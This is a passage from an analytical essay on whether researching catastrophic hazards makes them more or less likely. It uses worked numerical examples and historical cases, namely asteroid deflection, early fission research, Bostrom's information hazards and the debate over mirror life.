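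Founders Pledge makes a good case that this kind of attack is very unlikely. But natural impacts are very unlikely too, and Founders Pledge does not show that the probability of misuse is below 1 in 500,000 a year. It also accepts that the danger may grow if people settle other planets. Settlers on Mars would be nearer the asteroid belt, might routinely move asteroids for mining, and would not suffer from the damage to Earth.

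Surveys strengthen the case for waiting. Once astronomers have shown that about 95% of large asteroids won't hit this century, a standing system would protect people only from the few they haven't found, and from comets if it could respond in time. For asteroids alone, the system would then reduce the danger only if the probability of misuse were below about 1 in 9 million a year. Waiting is riskier with comets, because a few months' warning would not be enough to invent a defence. However, Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against comets was unaffordable and would bring worse dangers.

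The objection has less force against a system that can move only small asteroids. The spacecraft that hit Dimorphos could not have turned a kilometre-sized asteroid towards the Earth. A similar spacecraft built to protect cities would let an attacker destroy a region, but nuclear weapons can already do that more quickly. Governments could develop such spacecraft now and leave nuclear deflection until astronomers find a large asteroid that requires it.

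## When finding out makes catastrophe more likely

A system that can deflect asteroids may increase danger because somebody could misuse it. Knowledge can also increase danger, sometimes even when everyone who has it means well.

### A clean result that licenses a risk

Suppose that the project in the running example brings a benefit of 20 whenever it runs, and that a catastrophe costs 1,000. Without research, going ahead is worth

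20 − (0.05 × 1,000) = −30.

The directors refuse, so the project has no chance of destroying the world.

Scientists then offer them the same imperfect test as before, which misses 20% of feasible hazards and clears the project 83% of the time. If the directors go ahead only when it does, they face a 1% chance of catastrophe, and their plan is worth

(0.83 × 20) − (0.01 × 1,000) = 16.6 − 10 = 6.6.

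This is better than the 0 they get by refusing, as Good's theorem leads us to expect, but the probability of catastrophe has risen from 0 to 1%.

Now suppose that a catastrophe costs only 200. Going ahead without research is worth 20 − 10 = 10, so the directors would have run the project anyway, with a 5% risk. The same test now cuts the risk to 1% and raises the value of their plan to 14.6. The effect of the test on the risk therefore depends on how bad the directors think a catastrophe would be:

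| Cost of catastrophe | Without the test | With the test | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 85 | Go ahead | Go ahead even after an alarm | Stays at 5% |
| 85 to 400 | Go ahead | Go ahead only if cleared | Falls from 5% to 1% |
| 400 to 1,660 | Refuse | Go ahead only if cleared | Rises from 0 to 1% |
| Above 1,660 | Refuse | Refuse even if cleared | Stays at 0 |

A defender of research can point to the last row. The test raises the risk only for directors who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe to go ahead with the project. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be more than 83 times as bad as the project is good will refuse to go ahead even after a clean result, and hardly any project is good enough to bring that ratio below 83.

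But directors may not count all the harm. If they value a catastrophe at −1,000 because they think mainly of their own company, while its value to everyone is −100,000, their plan is worth 6.6 to them and about −983 to the world. Good's theorem concerns only what the decision-maker wants. When other people want something different, changing who makes the decision, or what the decision-maker has to take into account, would help more than forbidding the test.

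Refusing a project can also be dangerous. Suppose this one would remove a separate 3% risk of catastrophe. Directors who care only about survival would still refuse to run it untested, since 5% is more than 3%. With the test, they go ahead if the project is cleared and live with the other danger if it isn't, so the total risk is about

1% + (0.17 × 3%) = 1.5%.

Here the test halves the risk even though the directors would have been cautious without it.

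### Reassurance that is false

The directors in the example know how often their test fails, but scientists can also be wrong in ways that nobody has measured. *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940), an article in *Scientific American*, described a French experiment on nuclear chain reactions. Some people feared that uranium in a laboratory might blow up New York. The French physicists found that the reaction "runs down and stops like an unwound clock". They cautioned that this might be true only of their set-up, a large mass of uranium under water, but according to the article most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan five years later.

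Anders Sandberg, who wrote with Ord about flawed safety arguments, discusses the article in a blog post that borrows its title, *Don't Worry*. He thinks the article was an honest account of what people knew, because it appeared two years before the American bomb project began. The experiment was correct, but it was a mistake to extend its result to conditions that engineers could create on purpose. Sandberg suggests that an argument of this kind works only if nobody can change the conditions, the result extends smoothly to new ones, or the danger really does depend on the thing shown to be impossible. Neither of the first two was true of chain reactions.

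Some leading physicists had made a similar mistake about nature. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that Ernest Rutherford told a friend that if the disintegration of atoms were a danger, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Otto Frisch, who helped explain fission, at first took the existence of uranium deposits as evidence that a chain reaction couldn't happen. Their reasoning resembles the cosmic-ray argument that colliders are safe, but it is much weaker, because cosmic rays have already caused collisions like those in a collider, whereas nature had never assembled a bomb. As Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, natural processes arrange matter at random and have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, but people who understand a danger can directly assemble the arrangement that produces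 it.

The 1940 article shows that reassurance can be false, but it is poor evidence that false reassurance makes people less safe, because governments and physicists kept investigating the bomb anyway. A mistaken belief that a weapon can't work may even protect people, since it discourages them from building the weapon as well as from guarding against it. False reassurance is more dangerous when people could cause the disaster by accident. If the physicists of 1945 had been wrong that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, their confidence would have removed the main reason not to set it off.

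Reassurance might also make people careless even when it is true. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, so that it saved almost none of the lives it should have. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied seat-belt laws. They found that belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belts encouraged careless driving. We can't infer much about laboratories from either study, because a few people there make rare decisions and have no series of small accidents to learn from.

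In the running example, carelessness after a clean result outweighs the benefit of the test only if it spreads beyond the tested project. Suppose that the directors would have run the project anyway, and that after a clean result they drop every precaution, so that a feasible hazard is certain to cause a catastrophe instead of 50% likely to. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 2%, which is twice what it would have been with proper care but still less than the 5% they would have faced without the test. If they instead keep their precautions, but the clean result makes them confident enough to run a second, untested project that they would otherwise have refused, the total risk is about 1% + 5% = 6%.

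Scientists can guard against both problems by stating which conditions a result covers and how often their method fails. This is the best answer to the worry about false reassurance, but it works only if people pay attention. The French physicists stated their conditions and Harrington passed the warning on, but under a headline that told readers not to worry.

### Proof that a weapon is possible

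An accurate and widely understood finding can still be dangerous if it tells people how to do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He distinguishes between

- *data hazards*, such as a blueprint for a weapon
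- *idea hazards*, in which a general idea is enough because a capable person can work out the details
- *attention hazards*, in which people already have access to the information but a discussion makes them notice it.

Showing that something is feasible can help others even if they learn nothing about how to do it, because they no longer risk spending years on something impossible. Drawing attention to a method can also help someone who wants to do harm, because they have countless methods to choose from. If experts concentrate publicly on the defences they think most urgent, they reveal where they think people are most vulnerable. Keeping quiet can also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. When news of fission research from Germany stopped for some months in 1939, Harrington's readers wondered whether the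 government was hiding a military secret.

Around the beginning of February that year, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to prevent an information hazard by asking Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about research on chain reactions so that Germany wouldn't benefit from it. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify giving up scientific openness. Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would work.

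In March, new measurements made a chain reaction look more likely, and Fermi changed his mind. Badash and colleagues describe how Szilard persuaded several American and British physicists, and the editor of the main American physics journal, to withhold such results. The agreement collapsed when a French team led by Frédéric Joliot published its own. The team's paper of 22 April reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which suggested that a chain reaction could sustain itself. Within days, a German physicist wrote to the education ministry in Berlin, and on 29 April the ministry's experts met to discuss uranium.

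This is good evidence that news of feasibility can prompt a weapons programme. It's less clear how much difference secrecy would have made. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. Badash and colleagues think there was no chance of suppressing the first news of fission in January, because several laboratories often make the same discovery independently when the field is ready for it. If so, the French paper probably brought the German work forward but wasn't its only cause. The most serious objection to secrecy is that it delays a dangerous discovery only until the next group makes it, and meanwhile keeps the information from people who could prepare.

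In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and people can't put a drawn ball back. As Nielsen reports, Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation.

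Whether a reaction is possible is fixed before anyone investigates it, just as the colour of each ball is fixed before anyone reaches into the urn. But people usually learn the colour by drawing the ball, and then it is too late to leave it there. Nielsen describes an imaginary planet where the air is carbon dioxide and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown there, and the idea of a fire that consumes the whole surface would seem absurd. The hazard has always existed, but the inhabitants are safe mainly because they don't know about it. Once they understand the chemistry, one of them could easily start such a fire.

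Nielsen regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, so he doesn't claim that we live on such a planet. He contrasts it with a "friendly world" in which technologies that make our destruction nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely. He admits that as a scientist he feels a strong pull to find out by proving that some easy route to disaster exists, but he thinks scientists ought to resist it. His advice makes sense for a proof that would itself serve as the recipe. It would be a mistake to extend it to all research on danger, because people who never study dangerous technologies can't warn others which ones to avoid.

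### The debate on mirror life

Biologists have recently had to decide how closely to study *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known living things. Nobody can make such an organism yet, but some scientists fear that one could spread uncontrollably and do irreversible harm to people and ecosystems.

Part of the concern about mirror life came from research into whether it was dangerous. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone at the foundation Open Philanthropy suggested looking into the risk, and that in 2019 the foundation began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity questions that included it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had spent years working towards creating mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that nobody should create them. Two of the 38 wrote in Think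 Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research with that goal had stopped. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have said they won't fund it.

This is close to the best result a study of a hazard can have, because people dropped a project they might otherwise have pursued. However, the claim that the research has stopped comes from the people who called for it to stop, and they can't rule out secret work. Giving up something at least a decade away is also easier than cancelling a project that is ready to start. The Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* argues that the halt held because the field was small and agreed about the harm, its pioneers were willing to give up their own work, and neither investors nor governments had a stake in getting there first. Szilard also had a small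 field to persuade, but he was trying to do it when Europe was months away from war.

The main argument for publishing the warning was that staying silent would not have kept people safe. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* says that, according to the technical report behind the warning, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. On that view, the scientists had to choose between revealing the danger now and letting somebody create mirror life later without understanding the danger.

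Zhu (2025), in *Nature*, agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but opposes halting basic research on mirror-image molecules, which could lead to new medicines. Zhu compares a halt to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, and argues that stopping basic work over such a distant possibility would justify restricting much of biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. Zhu would instead have governments update the rules as knowledge grows and use an easier milestone in synthetic biology as a checkpoint, after which Zhu expects there would still be time to act. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, also isn't worried about current research but suggests setting "some tripwires for the future".

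Zhu runs a laboratory in the field and declares competing interests, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. The warning's supporters also want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, so the two sides disagree mainly about how early to restrict the work between making useful molecules and making an organism. A checkpoint avoids giving up benefits because of a danger that may never become feasible. But it protects people only if the milestone is public and governments can pass effective rules before anyone gets much further. Governments often take years to agree on such rules, which favours preparing them before the milestone.

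"Feasible" covers two questions here, whether a mirror organism would be dangerous if it existed and whether anybody could make one. Scientists can learn a good deal about the danger from existing evidence, but research on how to make a mirror organism is harder to separate from progress towards making it. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project to assess the steps that could lead to mirror life, so that policymakers know what to monitor or restrict. A list of obstacles for regulators to preserve could also help somebody who wants to overcome them, and RAND says it will work with other organisations to minimise information hazards. Giving sensitive details only to policymakers would keep most of the benefit, but they would then have to justify restrictions to scientists who can't see all the reasons for them.

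Research on the danger could also lead people to take a risk they would otherwise have refused. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that the risks would not be severe. The default is therefore to refuse, as it was for the directors who valued a catastrophe at −1,000. If everyone obeyed that default, only a mistakenly reassuring study could raise the risk above zero. The protection this offers depends heavily on how strictly people interpret "convincingly". The scientists in Think Global Health doubt that designers could make mirror bacteria secure against deliberate misuse, so evidence that a careful laboratory could handle them safely shouldn't be enough.

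In practice not everyone will obey, which is the best reason to study a danger before somebody reaches it by accident. Suppose that a dangerous technology is feasible and that, if nobody investigates it, there is a 20% chance that somebody will create it unknowingly. A public warning attracts attention and doubles this to 40%, but it also leads to safeguards that stop a share *s* of the attempts. The probability becomes

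0.40 × (1 − *s*).

The warning reduces the risk if the safeguards stop more than half of the attempts. If they stop three quarters, the probability falls to 10%, but if they stop only a quarter, it rises to 30%.

An early warning is more likely to pass this test than a late one. While nobody can build a technology yet, people who want to misuse it can do little with the news that it may be feasible, but funders and governments can start work on safeguards at once. Szilard had almost no lead time, because German officials could act on the French paper within a week. The scientists who warned about mirror life thought they had at least ten years.
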